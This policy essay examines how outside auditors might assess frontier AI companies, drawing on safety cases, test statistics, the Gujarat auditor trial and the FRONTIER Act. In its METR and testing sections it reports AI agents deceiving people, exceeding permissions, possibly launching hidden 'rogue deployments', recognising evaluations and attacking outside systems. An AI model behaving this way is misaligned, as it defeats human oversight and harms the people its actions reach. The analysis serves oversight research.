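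The White House accord should lead to more audits. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put in place minimum internal standards for their safety controls, so some auditors may start before the standards they audit against are final.

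### How a compliance audit goes wrong

The most common problem is likely to be a promise too vague for an auditor to show that it was broken. Anthropic's policy contains both firm and vague promises. The company will share its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, which an auditor can check by counting. It will also "strive to avoid" making its safety goals less ambitious merely because it cannot meet them, and an auditor would have to prove the company's motive to show a breach. Some promises are firm but depend on the company's own judgement. For example, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. An auditor can check whether the company met the deadline, but should also ask why it made the determination when it did.

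Homewood and colleagues want companies to replace optional wording with conditions, so that "we may consult outside experts" would become a statement of when the company will consult them. Until companies do this, an auditor should report vague promises as untestable rather than kept. If every promise in a report passes, including those that begin with "may" or "strive", the auditor has probably counted vague promises as kept.

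A company can also change its framework shortly before an audit. Suppose that in December the company with the biological tests changes "before internal use" to "within 14 days of internal use". If the auditor applies the new wording to the whole year, they will miss the breach involving Version C. The auditor can avoid this by judging each decision against the framework in force that day, and listing each version of the framework and its dates in the report.

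Auditing a company against its own framework could take some work even when the company has done nothing wrong. Anthropic adopted five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, so an auditor covering the first seven months of that year would need six, including the version in force when the year began. Anthropic makes the job easier by promising to publish each version by the date it takes effect, with a log of the changes. But it handles some legal duties in separate documents, so an auditor in Illinois would first have to establish which document is the framework the law requires.

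It is harder to detect a company that documents its safety procedures without meaningfully following them. In one example from Homewood and colleagues, a company tries to keep a safety case (a written argument that a model is safe enough) accurate after release by naming two people to monitor it, reviewing possible threats every quarter and holding a meeting after each release. An auditor could mark every step as complete even if the two monitors never read the safety case and the meetings lasted five minutes. Suspicious signs include approvals signed minutes apart, identical comments on different models, and files created after the decisions they were supposed to guide. The auditor could also check by asking a monitor to explain the last change to the safety case. Because staff may behave better during an audit, the auditor should choose past dates to examine and not tell the company in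 advance which ones.

Finally, a company with a weak framework can earn a clean report without deceiving the auditor. An auditor could confirm that the company tested all 14 versions on time even if staff kept using a dangerous one, because the company never promised to act if a model failed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that even the fuller frameworks of leading companies sometimes lack numerical thresholds and do not specify who has the authority to decide.

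Anthropic's policy shows how much a framework's content affects what an audit can establish. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how the original version committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. An auditor could have checked whether the safeguards were ready and, if not, whether the company had paused. Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

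That argument may be right, but the change leaves an auditor with fewer substantive promises to check. Anthropic still promises to delay its work if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model but has no strong argument that the risk is contained. Under its terms, the yearly review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

A strict framework can make a company look worse than its competitors. A developer that makes 50 precise promises and breaks three will have three deviations in its audit report, while one that makes five vague promises may have none. Anyone comparing the reports should read the frameworks too.

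## Judging whether the safeguards are good enough

A company can keep every promise in its framework and still release a dangerous model, because it wrote the promises itself. An adequacy assessment therefore needs a standard that the company did not choose. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compares checking compliance and judging adequacy to grading an essay. A professor can quickly see whether a student answered the question, but needs much longer to judge whether the argument is sound.

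The developer in the earlier examples holds back any model that takes over at least eight of 40 simulated networks. An assessor judging whether that threshold is adequate asks what a model that takes over seven could do to a hospital, which the framework doesn't cover.

None of the three state laws clearly requires an outsider to make this judgement, though the FRONTIER Act would for very large developers.

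### Benefits, thresholds and best practice

Under the July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act, safeguards are adequate if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The assessor must consider the probability and size of both.

Suppose an assessor expects a model to bring $20 billion in benefits and thinks a catastrophe involving it would cost $1 trillion. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $1 billion and the model passes easily. It fails only if the chance exceeds 1 in 50, because the expected loss is then greater than the benefits. Nobody can yet estimate this chance precisely, so one honest assessor might say 1 in 200 and pass the model while another says 1 in 20 and fails it.

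The test also compares totals, which could excuse a company from adding a cheap safeguard. If a model has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, a $10 million filter that cut the chance to 1 in 1,000 would prevent $9 billion in expected losses. Read literally, the bill would not require the filter, because the model passes the test without it. British workplace-safety law would handle this case better, since it requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. The bill's test also does not account for who bears the risk, though many of the people exposed to a catastrophe may never use the model.

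ARI's president, Brad Carson, objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill leaves this cost-benefit analysis to companies with a strong incentive to release risky models. He is right about the first release, because the bill does not make a developer wait for an assessor's report. But the company's analysis is not final, because the assessor later weighs the same costs and benefits.

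A fixed capability threshold would be simpler to apply. It limits what a model may be able to do without extra safeguards, so an assessor can run a test and compare the score. But tests become less informative as models improve. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes many frontier models scoring highly on routine cybersecurity tests, which makes their real abilities hard to measure. King similarly opposes writing technical standards into a statute because today's numbers will soon be wrong and may not even apply to future systems.

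A threshold could instead limit the probability of harm, for example to 1 in 10,000 a year. That probability is closer to what the public cares about, but no single test measures it. The assessor has to combine estimates of how many people would try to misuse the model, how often they would succeed and how much damage would follow.

Industry best practice gives the assessor something more concrete to compare against. If four competitors check every employee who can copy model weights and the fifth does not, the fifth needs to explain why. This method works well for security and governance, where other industries have long experience, but badly when the whole industry is behind, as the low scores that Stelling, Murray and colleagues gave to published frameworks suggest it is.

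### The safety case

In a safety case, the developer sets out step by step why it believes a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step, and the assessor looks for flaws. Britain formally introduced the method for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute has published sketches of what such cases might look like.

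A developer might claim that criminals without hacking skills cannot use its model to shut down a hospital, and support this with three narrower claims:

- even without safeguards, the model rarely succeeds against networks like a hospital's;
- a filter blocks most requests that would help an attacker;
- staff notice the remaining attackers and suspend their accounts in time.

The developer has to give evidence for each claim and explain why that evidence is enough. Suppose the filter misses 1 harmful request in 100 and the monitoring misses 1 in 10. Together they miss 1 in 1,000, provided their mistakes are unrelated. If the monitoring misses every request that the filter misses, together they still miss 1 in 100. Testing each safeguard separately would not show this, so the assessor should ask for evidence that the safeguards fail independently.

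Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering at the University of York, think AI researchers use the method's name without following enough of the method itself. They cite one published example that supports a claim of "no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly with evidence, without the argument that should connect the two.

They also object that AI safety cases mostly serve to justify releasing a finished model. Engineers trust an aircraft engine because of the decisions they made throughout its design, and the final tests are only one step. On this view, a developer should start its safety case before training and keep revising it until it retires the model. A case written just before release can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision the developer has already made.

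The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has criticised safety cases more broadly, arguing that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. That answers part of the criticism, but a developer who has to argue that its model is safe will still be tempted to look for supporting evidence. Some researchers would balance this with a "risk case" arguing that the model is unsafe. British defence authorities considered using risk cases for their own systems but rejected the idea.

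The choice of standard can decide the result. Suppose a model takes over seven of the 40 networks and should bring $20 billion in benefits. The assessor puts the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe at 1 in 500. The company's safeguards match its competitors', but it has never explained why seven networks is a safe number.

| Standard | What the assessor asks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits against risk | Do $20 billion in benefits exceed an expected loss of $2 billion? | Pass |
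| Capability threshold of eight networks | Did the model take over fewer than eight? | Pass |
| Risk threshold of 1 in 10,000 | Is the chance of catastrophe below the limit? | Fail |
| Best practice | Are the safeguards as good as those of leading competitors? | Pass |
| Safety case | Has the company shown that this model is safe enough for this use? | Fail, until it explains the seven |

A regulator could reasonably use best practice as a minimum and a safety case for whatever is particular to the model. It should choose its standard, whatever that is, before anyone sees the test results.

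### How an assessment runs

The assessor starts with threat models, which describe who or what could cause a catastrophe, by what route and with what resources. For the hospital, the threat might be five criminals with $50,000, three months and no expert hacker. Another threat might be the company's own AI agents exceeding their permissions on its research computers. The assessor should draft a list before reading the company's, because that makes it easier to notice what the company left out.

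Capability evaluations then measure whether the model could do what each threat model requires. Testers remove the model's refusals and give it the kind of tools an attacker would have. Before trusting a low score, they should run the same tests on a model known to have the dangerous ability. If the tests don't detect the ability in that model, a low score for the new model is very weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

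*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that how much a clean result means also depends on how often the tests raise false alarms. Suppose a testing team would report a dangerous ability in 90 per cent of the models that have it and 10 per cent of those that don't. If the team finds nothing, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. If the team would instead report the ability in 85 per cent of the models that don't have it, finding nothing lowers the odds by only a third. Kaur, who works at the security company APIsec, notes that laboratories often build reference models with known abilities but almost never report how well their tests detect those abilities.

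These evaluations can be dangerous too. The UK AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after AI agents acted against real people during one of them. The institute restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. By the start of October, it could resume most of the work. Any assessor planning such tests needs similar precautions and time to build them.

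Next, the assessor tests the safeguards by having experts try to defeat them. According to a UK government announcement about the institute's work, the time its experts needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. Yet they found a way around every system they tested. Several hours of work might deter a casual attacker, but it is a small fraction of the three months the five criminals have.

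In reviewing governance, an adequacy assessor judges whether the company would act on bad news. A compliance auditor confirms that the chief risk officer signed the test report. The adequacy assessor asks whether the officer has ever stopped a release, how long they had to read the report, and whether their bonus depends on the release date. Under the FRONTIER Act, the assessment would cover the company's framework as well as its governance, risk monitoring and internal use of its models.

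Finally, the assessor recommends corrective actions. The FRONTIER Act requires an assessment report at least every six months. The report goes to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time. The company has 14 days to tell the assessor what it has done or will do about the recommendations. The assessor then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those steps are enough. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the company sends the Under Secretary the main findings and the assessor's opinion.

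Suppose the assessor finds that nobody reads safety alerts at weekends and recommends hiring weekend staff. The company offers an automated warning instead, which the assessor calls inadequate. The bill provides fines for a company that does not respond, but it does not expressly require the company to hire anyone. The Under Secretary would have to write regulations specifying when corrective action is mandatory, and the value of the assessment would depend heavily on those regulations.

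### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is one such assessment, though it was voluntary. It covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. METR focused on a single threat, asking whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

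Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the unedited text of their reasoning. The companies also shared unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their unpublished information could appear in the public report, but had no right to approve the report itself.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) organised the evidence by means, motive and opportunity. The evidence on means included six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks. When results were easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement and at anticipating an opponent.

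METR judged motive mainly from incidents, including some the companies had reported privately and some cheating in its own tests. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious steps to gain lasting power. On opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality.

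METR concluded that agents plausibly could have started a small rogue deployment. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

This is a useful limit on the risk, but METR did not decide whether the risk was acceptable. "Plausibly" is not a probability, so it could not go directly into the FRONTIER Act's comparison of benefits and risks. The threat was also narrow, since four companies with excellent control of their own agents could still be selling models that help people make weapons.

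The terms of the pilot left further gaps. Any company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the release of its information. METR left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main conclusions. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, so readers cannot tell which one had the weakest safeguards, as any regulator would want to. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

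The findings also went out of date quickly. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. In July, four months after the assessment period ended, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Those agents were running on experimental models, so a conclusion about the agents in March could not have shown that the July agents were safe.

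### What a clean test result supports

The arithmetic for sampling a company's decisions also works for testing its safeguards. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n*, the chance that *n* independent tests all come out clean, at 5 per cent and solving for the failure rate *p* gives a simple rule:

95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3/*n*

So 300 clean tests support only the claim that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. To claim that it is below 1 in 10,000, the assessor needs about 30,000 clean tests. The table assumes that each test costs $50, which is cheap for a simulated cyberattack.

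| Claim about the failure rate | Clean tests needed | Cost | Failures still possible in a million dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 per cent | 300 | $15,000 | Up to 10,000 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $150,000 | Up to 1,000 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $1.5 million | Up to 100 |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $15 million | Up to 10 |

Most published tests fall far short of the lower rows. Kaur examined eight well-known sets of test questions. A perfect score on the largest, which had 2,100 questions, would support a claim of no more than about one failure in 700. Kaur sees some value in such tests, since a few hundred questions are enough to detect a common failure, but that is far too few to detect rare, catastrophic ones.

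The number of tests required should also depend on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator that starts out undecided and thinks releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. If an unsafe model fails 1 per cent of the time and an acceptable one half as often, the regulator needs 915 tests without a failure before approving. If the unsafe model fails once in 10,000 cases, the regulator needs about 92,000.

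All these figures assume that the tests are independent, but real tests seldom are. Test writers often produce many versions of one question, and a model that handles the first will probably handle the rest. If 300 questions come in families of 25, and the answers within each family are even slightly correlated (0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1), the 300 questions provide only as much information as about 88 independent ones. The upper bound then rises from 1 per cent to about 3.4 per cent.

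The test questions also have to resemble what the model will face. Kaur compared two popular test sets with about 9,000 real user queries and found that the test questions resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Most users are not attackers, so this doesn't prove that the tests are unlike real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

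Regulators could choose a more cautious formula. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes certifying AI systems against a fixed failure rate using Hoeffding's inequality, a general statistical bound. After 300 tests without a failure, its standard form gives an upper limit of about 7 per cent, compared with 1 per cent under the simpler rule. The paper acknowledges that this could force developers to retrain or abandon models that are in fact safe. With either formula, the true rate could still be above the limit, and legislators would have to decide how large a chance of that to accept.

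Models are also learning to tell when someone is evaluating them, as Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios. This makes a clean result weaker evidence. If a model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in all of those, 300 clean tests include only about 30 informative ones, and the upper bound rises to about 10 per cent. The assessor doesn't know which 30. If the model recognises every test, running more gives no further evidence.

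Testing can still show that safeguards are inadequate, because a model that misbehaves even when it may have detected the test has a real problem. To show that safeguards are adequate, assessors will need more evidence from other sources, such as records of real use, past incidents and technical limits on the damage a misbehaving model could do. But records of real use may become harder to rely on. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) describes AI systems losing several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour.

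### Whether the methods can keep pace

Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, a Scientific American article from September 2026, reports that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team. He also wants auditors to observe models outside tests. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the non-profit AI lab Transluce, answered that sampling ordinary use does not reveal new problems before they happen. Both points seem right, so an assessor needs tests as well as records of real use. Steinhardt also said that his field does not "really know how to solve" the problem of models that adapt to whoever is questioning them.

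Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days with a new model instead of weeks, often through a single usage-limited connection that they share with other testers. If that connection allowed 100 tests an hour, 30,000 tests would take twelve and a half days without a break. Better tests can also be expensive. One evaluation company considered building a harder cybersecurity test from unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each.

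According to Chan, testers face short deadlines and limited access because companies let them in voluntarily, and testers have to stay on good terms with those companies. If he is right, part of the problem is legal rather than scientific, and a right of access like the one in the FRONTIER Act would help.

King is more hopeful. He expects licensed assessors to compete on reputation and to update their methods faster than Congress could amend a statute. The bill encourages this by requiring licence applicants to explain how their methods will keep up with the technology. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) similarly predicts that independent verification will become a field of its own and attract engineers. These forecasts concern a market that hardly exists and that Carson thinks will take years to set up. But METR's report gives them some support, because the four companies allowed METR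 more access and editorial independence than it had in earlier evaluations.

Money and legal rights could provide more assessors, longer tests and better access, but they would do less to improve the science of testing. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology says it is "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, in *Loss of Oversight*, drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how AI systems may become harder to audit. On present evidence, the sceptics have the better case for doubting that assessors can prove a model is safe, though the optimists may be right that assessors will get better at finding faults.

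Assessors could also start earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that checks just before release come too late because a capable model with harmful aims could do damage during training or internal testing. Feakins and colleagues make a similar recommendation for safety cases. An earlier start would give assessors months instead of days.

They would still have to revise their conclusions when a model changed. Under the FRONTIER Act, an assessor who decides that an earlier finding of adequate safeguards no longer holds must report this within seven days. But the seven days start only when the assessor decides this, so one who reviews the company twice a year could report a problem months after it arose without breaking the rule.

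## Who the auditors are, who licenses them and who pays them

An AI company usually chooses its own auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm again. An auditor who writes a critical report may lose that client and put off others. The Illinois law bans fees that depend on the result, and the FRONTIER Act would too, but neither stops a company from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year.

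AI audits are too new to show how much harm this does. Factories, accounting firms and credit rating agencies have had the same arrangement for decades, and researchers have tested a remedy in one of these industries.

### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute had been required to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions.

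Plants chose and paid their own auditors, although the system had strong safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified each audit team every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

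The trial covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in a reformed system and left 240 in the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover an honest audit.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20 per cent of the readings.
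- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned more.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29 per cent | About 5 per cent |
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just below the limit (75 to 100 per cent of it) | 73 per cent | 39 per cent |
| Engineers' readings of airborne particles in the same range | 19 per cent | 14 per cent |

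Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. Since the firms were the same, the difference came from the incentives.

The reform also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Capping the most extreme readings lowers this estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

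The trial tested all four parts together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began, which suggests that they mattered. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without re-checks, a plant could cancel out the higher fee with a bribe. Even with re-checks, auditors who were not randomly assigned would have a reason to be known for leniency, because plants would still be choosing them.

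### Accountants and credit raters

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms when its client Enron, an energy company, collapsed in 2001 after publishing misleading accounts for years. In 2000, Andersen had earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for the company. Andersen collapsed too, which the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* cites as proof that one fraud can destroy an auditor. The risk of collapse is supposed to keep auditors honest, but it did not protect Enron's investors, perhaps because the partners on a large account gain from it long before the firm suffers. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a private, non-profit body that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. The act also restricted the other services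 that auditors can sell to the companies they audit. Duflo and colleagues recount that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, wanted to require companies to change audit firms periodically. Congress did not adopt the idea. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, though a committee of the board now makes the choice instead of the managers.

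Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay, and the borrowers usually pay them for it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave top ratings to many securities built from risky mortgages. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of one agency in which the team that monitored existing ratings judged complex debt securities more accurately than the more business-minded team that issued the ratings. In another study, the ratings of an agency paid by borrowers differed most from those of an agency paid by investors where the first seemed to have the most business at stake. In 2008 New York's attorney general persuaded the agencies to require payment upfront, so that a borrower could not withhold the fee after a poor rating. Like the Illinois ban on result-based fees, this still lets the borrower go elsewhere next time. The US Senate voted in 2010 for a board that would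 assign agencies to certain new securities, but the final law ordered a study and left the decision to the markets regulator.

When they published their results, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

### What carries over to AI companies

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. The re-checks, however, would carry over well to compliance audits. If an auditor reports that a company finished its biological tests before anyone used a model, a second auditor can check that claim against the same logs. Suppose the first audit covered 50 promises and wrongly reported three as kept. A second auditor who re-examined ten of the 50 at random would have about a 50 per cent chance of picking at least one of those three.

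Re-checks would work less well for assessments of whether a safeguard is good enough. The Gujarat engineers could compare two measurements of the same chimney, but two honest assessors may disagree about the same safeguard, so a difference between them would not show that either had been lenient.

The number of clients also affects an auditor's incentives. Suppose an auditor has *n* equally valuable clients and finds a serious breach at one of them. If the auditor reports it, that client leaves and *n* − 1 remain. If the auditor hides it, all *n* stay, unless somebody finds out, in which case the auditor loses its licence and every client. With *p* as the chance of discovery, hiding the breach leaves the auditor with *n*(1 − *p*) clients on average. Hiding therefore pays whenever:

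*p* < 1/*n*

An audit team in Gujarat could take up to 15 plants a year, so a chance of discovery above about 7 per cent would have been enough to deter it from hiding a breach. An AI auditor with three clients would need a chance above 33 per cent. These figures leave out professional pride and the possibility that the client would stay after a bad report, both of which make honesty more attractive. Still, a market with five to ten customers probably needs more re-checking than Gujarat's 20 per cent. Assigning auditors would help, because the client could no longer dismiss an auditor for reporting a breach.

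The Gujarat regulator also punished polluters. In the year before the trial, it had water or electricity cut off at about 10 per cent of the plants. An accurate report could therefore lead to punishment, which gave dirty plants a reason to clean up. AI regulators have hardly begun to build a record of punishing violations. Without one, honest audits would give the public better information but might not change what companies do.

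The Gujarat case also suggests how a regulator could spot lenient auditing. Invented measurements cluster just inside the limit instead of scattering as real ones do. If a company promises to hold back any model that takes control of eight or more of 40 simulated networks, and its auditor confirms scores of six or seven for model after model, someone else should repeat the tests. The scores might still be accurate, since a developer may deliberately stop just short of its own threshold.

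Another warning sign is a price too low for the work an audit is said to include. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit deep enough to check whether a company follows its release rules costs $1 million or more. A $150,000 audit described as equally deep probably relies on what the company told the auditor.

### Licensing the auditors

Licensing lets a government keep out auditors who lack the skill or independence for the work. Licensing alone isn't enough, since every private auditor in the Gujarat trial was certified.

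Three states passed laws on outside audits in 2026, according to the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group whose staff advised on some of them. In California, Senate Bill 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups to set standards and procedures for independent verification organizations (IVOs). Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. A register lists who is in business, so how well it screens for quality will depend on the standards behind it.

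Virginia's HB 797 only directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of IVOs and recommend a law, which the legislature could consider in early 2027.

Illinois, the third state, requires audits but has no register of auditors. California will have one, though SB 53 does not require developers to hire an auditor. Most of the large developers are based in California, so an auditor who visited their offices for an Illinois audit would presumably have to register there.

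The FRONTIER Act would create a duty to hire an assessor and a federal licence for assessors. Under the July 2026 text from the U.S. House of Representatives, an organisation applying to become an IVO would submit a plan to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The plan would describe the organisation's tests and methods, the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors, and how it would prescribe corrective action and check that the company took it. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. Panels of experts could advise on particular risks.

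A licensed IVO would report at least every six months. It could hire specialists for part of an assessment but would remain responsible for all of it. The Under Secretary would have to revoke its licence if:

- its plan was materially misleading or inaccurate;
- it departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work;
- a change compromised its independence from the industry;
- its methods became obsolete;
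- it failed to meet its duties under the act;
- a model it had verified turned out not to have adequate safeguards.

An IVO could avoid the last of these by showing that it had identified the problem, recommended an adequate remedy, and been ignored. This protection is sensible, but it gives a cautious IVO a reason to list every possible weakness in every report, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

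The licence matters more because the bill removes most of the threat of lawsuits. If an assessed model caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only for death or serious physical injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct. Without some protection, few organisations would accept the work, since a single judgment could exceed anything they might earn. But a careless IVO would have little to fear from victims and would worry mainly about the Under Secretary.

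The bill has a possible equivalent of the Gujarat re-checks. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate earlier findings. But the bill does not set a minimum number of these re-checks or require a different IVO to carry them out, and an organisation asked to check its own work will usually confirm it.

The weakest part of the scheme is that each very large developer would hire an IVO of its choice from the licensed ones. The bill's bans on financial ties and result-based fees cover only compliance auditors. For IVOs, it leaves conflicts of interest and funding to later regulations, which could be stronger or weak.

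The U.S. House of Representatives sent the bill, which has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, to two committees on 23 July 2026. The House had taken no further recorded action by September, and no revised text appears to have been published since. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

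### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 also calls for outside auditors, but on a voluntary basis. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, but not Microsoft or Amazon. President Trump issued an executive order alongside the accord. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

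The companies made four commitments:

- to adopt internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended;
- to give an internal team enough authority to stop models from hacking or getting into systems they should not;
- to have an independent outsider assess them;
- to have an independent committee of the board review the company's progress.

The accord contained no dates. A government task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, is responsible for carrying it out. The task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on the following deadlines, which Stan took from a White House statement. The statement lists SpaceX in place of xAI.

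| Deadline | Commitment | What the deadline does not settle |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can stop a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | What the auditor may see, and when the audit must be finished |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How soon the controls must work |
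| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Who decides whether the standards are high enough |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a board committee of independent members to check on compliance | What happens if the committee does not meet |

By early December, none of the six appeared to have named its auditor. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on 31 December for an audit that starts in the summer.

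The accord also has no penalties. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of it as "nonbinding", and Duball notes that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that the accord was only a start. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

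Pascal is right that the accord cannot force a reluctant company to do anything, but it could still be useful. The companies have made specific public promises with dates, and in January anyone will be able to ask each of them who its auditor is. The answers will give some indication of how seriously each company takes the accord, since hiring an experienced evaluator and publishing the terms goes well beyond paying existing consultants for a short review.

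### Who should choose and who should pay

Governments could let companies choose their auditors, assign auditors to them, pay auditors from a levy on the industry, use government staff to do the audits, or delegate the audits to an industry body. Some of these options can be combined, as in Gujarat, where auditors were randomly assigned and paid centrally.

| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness | Who supports or uses it |
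|---|---|---|---|
| The company chooses and pays | Quick to start, and the company can find the right expertise | The auditor may fear losing the client | Illinois, the FRONTIER Act and the White House accord |
| A regulator assigns auditors at random | The company cannot shop for leniency | Needs several qualified auditors without conflicts | Tested in Gujarat; absent from the state laws and the FRONTIER Act |
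| A levy on companies pays the auditors | The fee no longer comes from the client | Does little if the company still chooses | Gujarat used a central fund, though the researchers raised the money |
| Government staff do the work | No client to keep | Depends on public budgets and on resisting political pressure | The Institute for Security and Technology raises it as an option |
| An industry body sets and applies the rules | Technical knowledge and money are close at hand | Members write the rules they must follow | The White House may allow it |

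OpenAI supports letting AI companies choose their own assessors, at least as the FRONTIER Act would arrange it. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief of global affairs, had endorsed that part of the bill, the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment. This endorsement gives little indication of whether OpenAI would accept an assessor chosen by someone else.

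Government staff would avoid the commercial conflict of interest. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are only about five frontier laboratories, and that a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than one run by a private industry built from scratch. With so few companies, this is a strong argument if the government can hire the staff. But a government team has its own pressures, because an administration that wants American companies to stay ahead of China, or that uses their models itself, may not welcome a finding that delays one of them.

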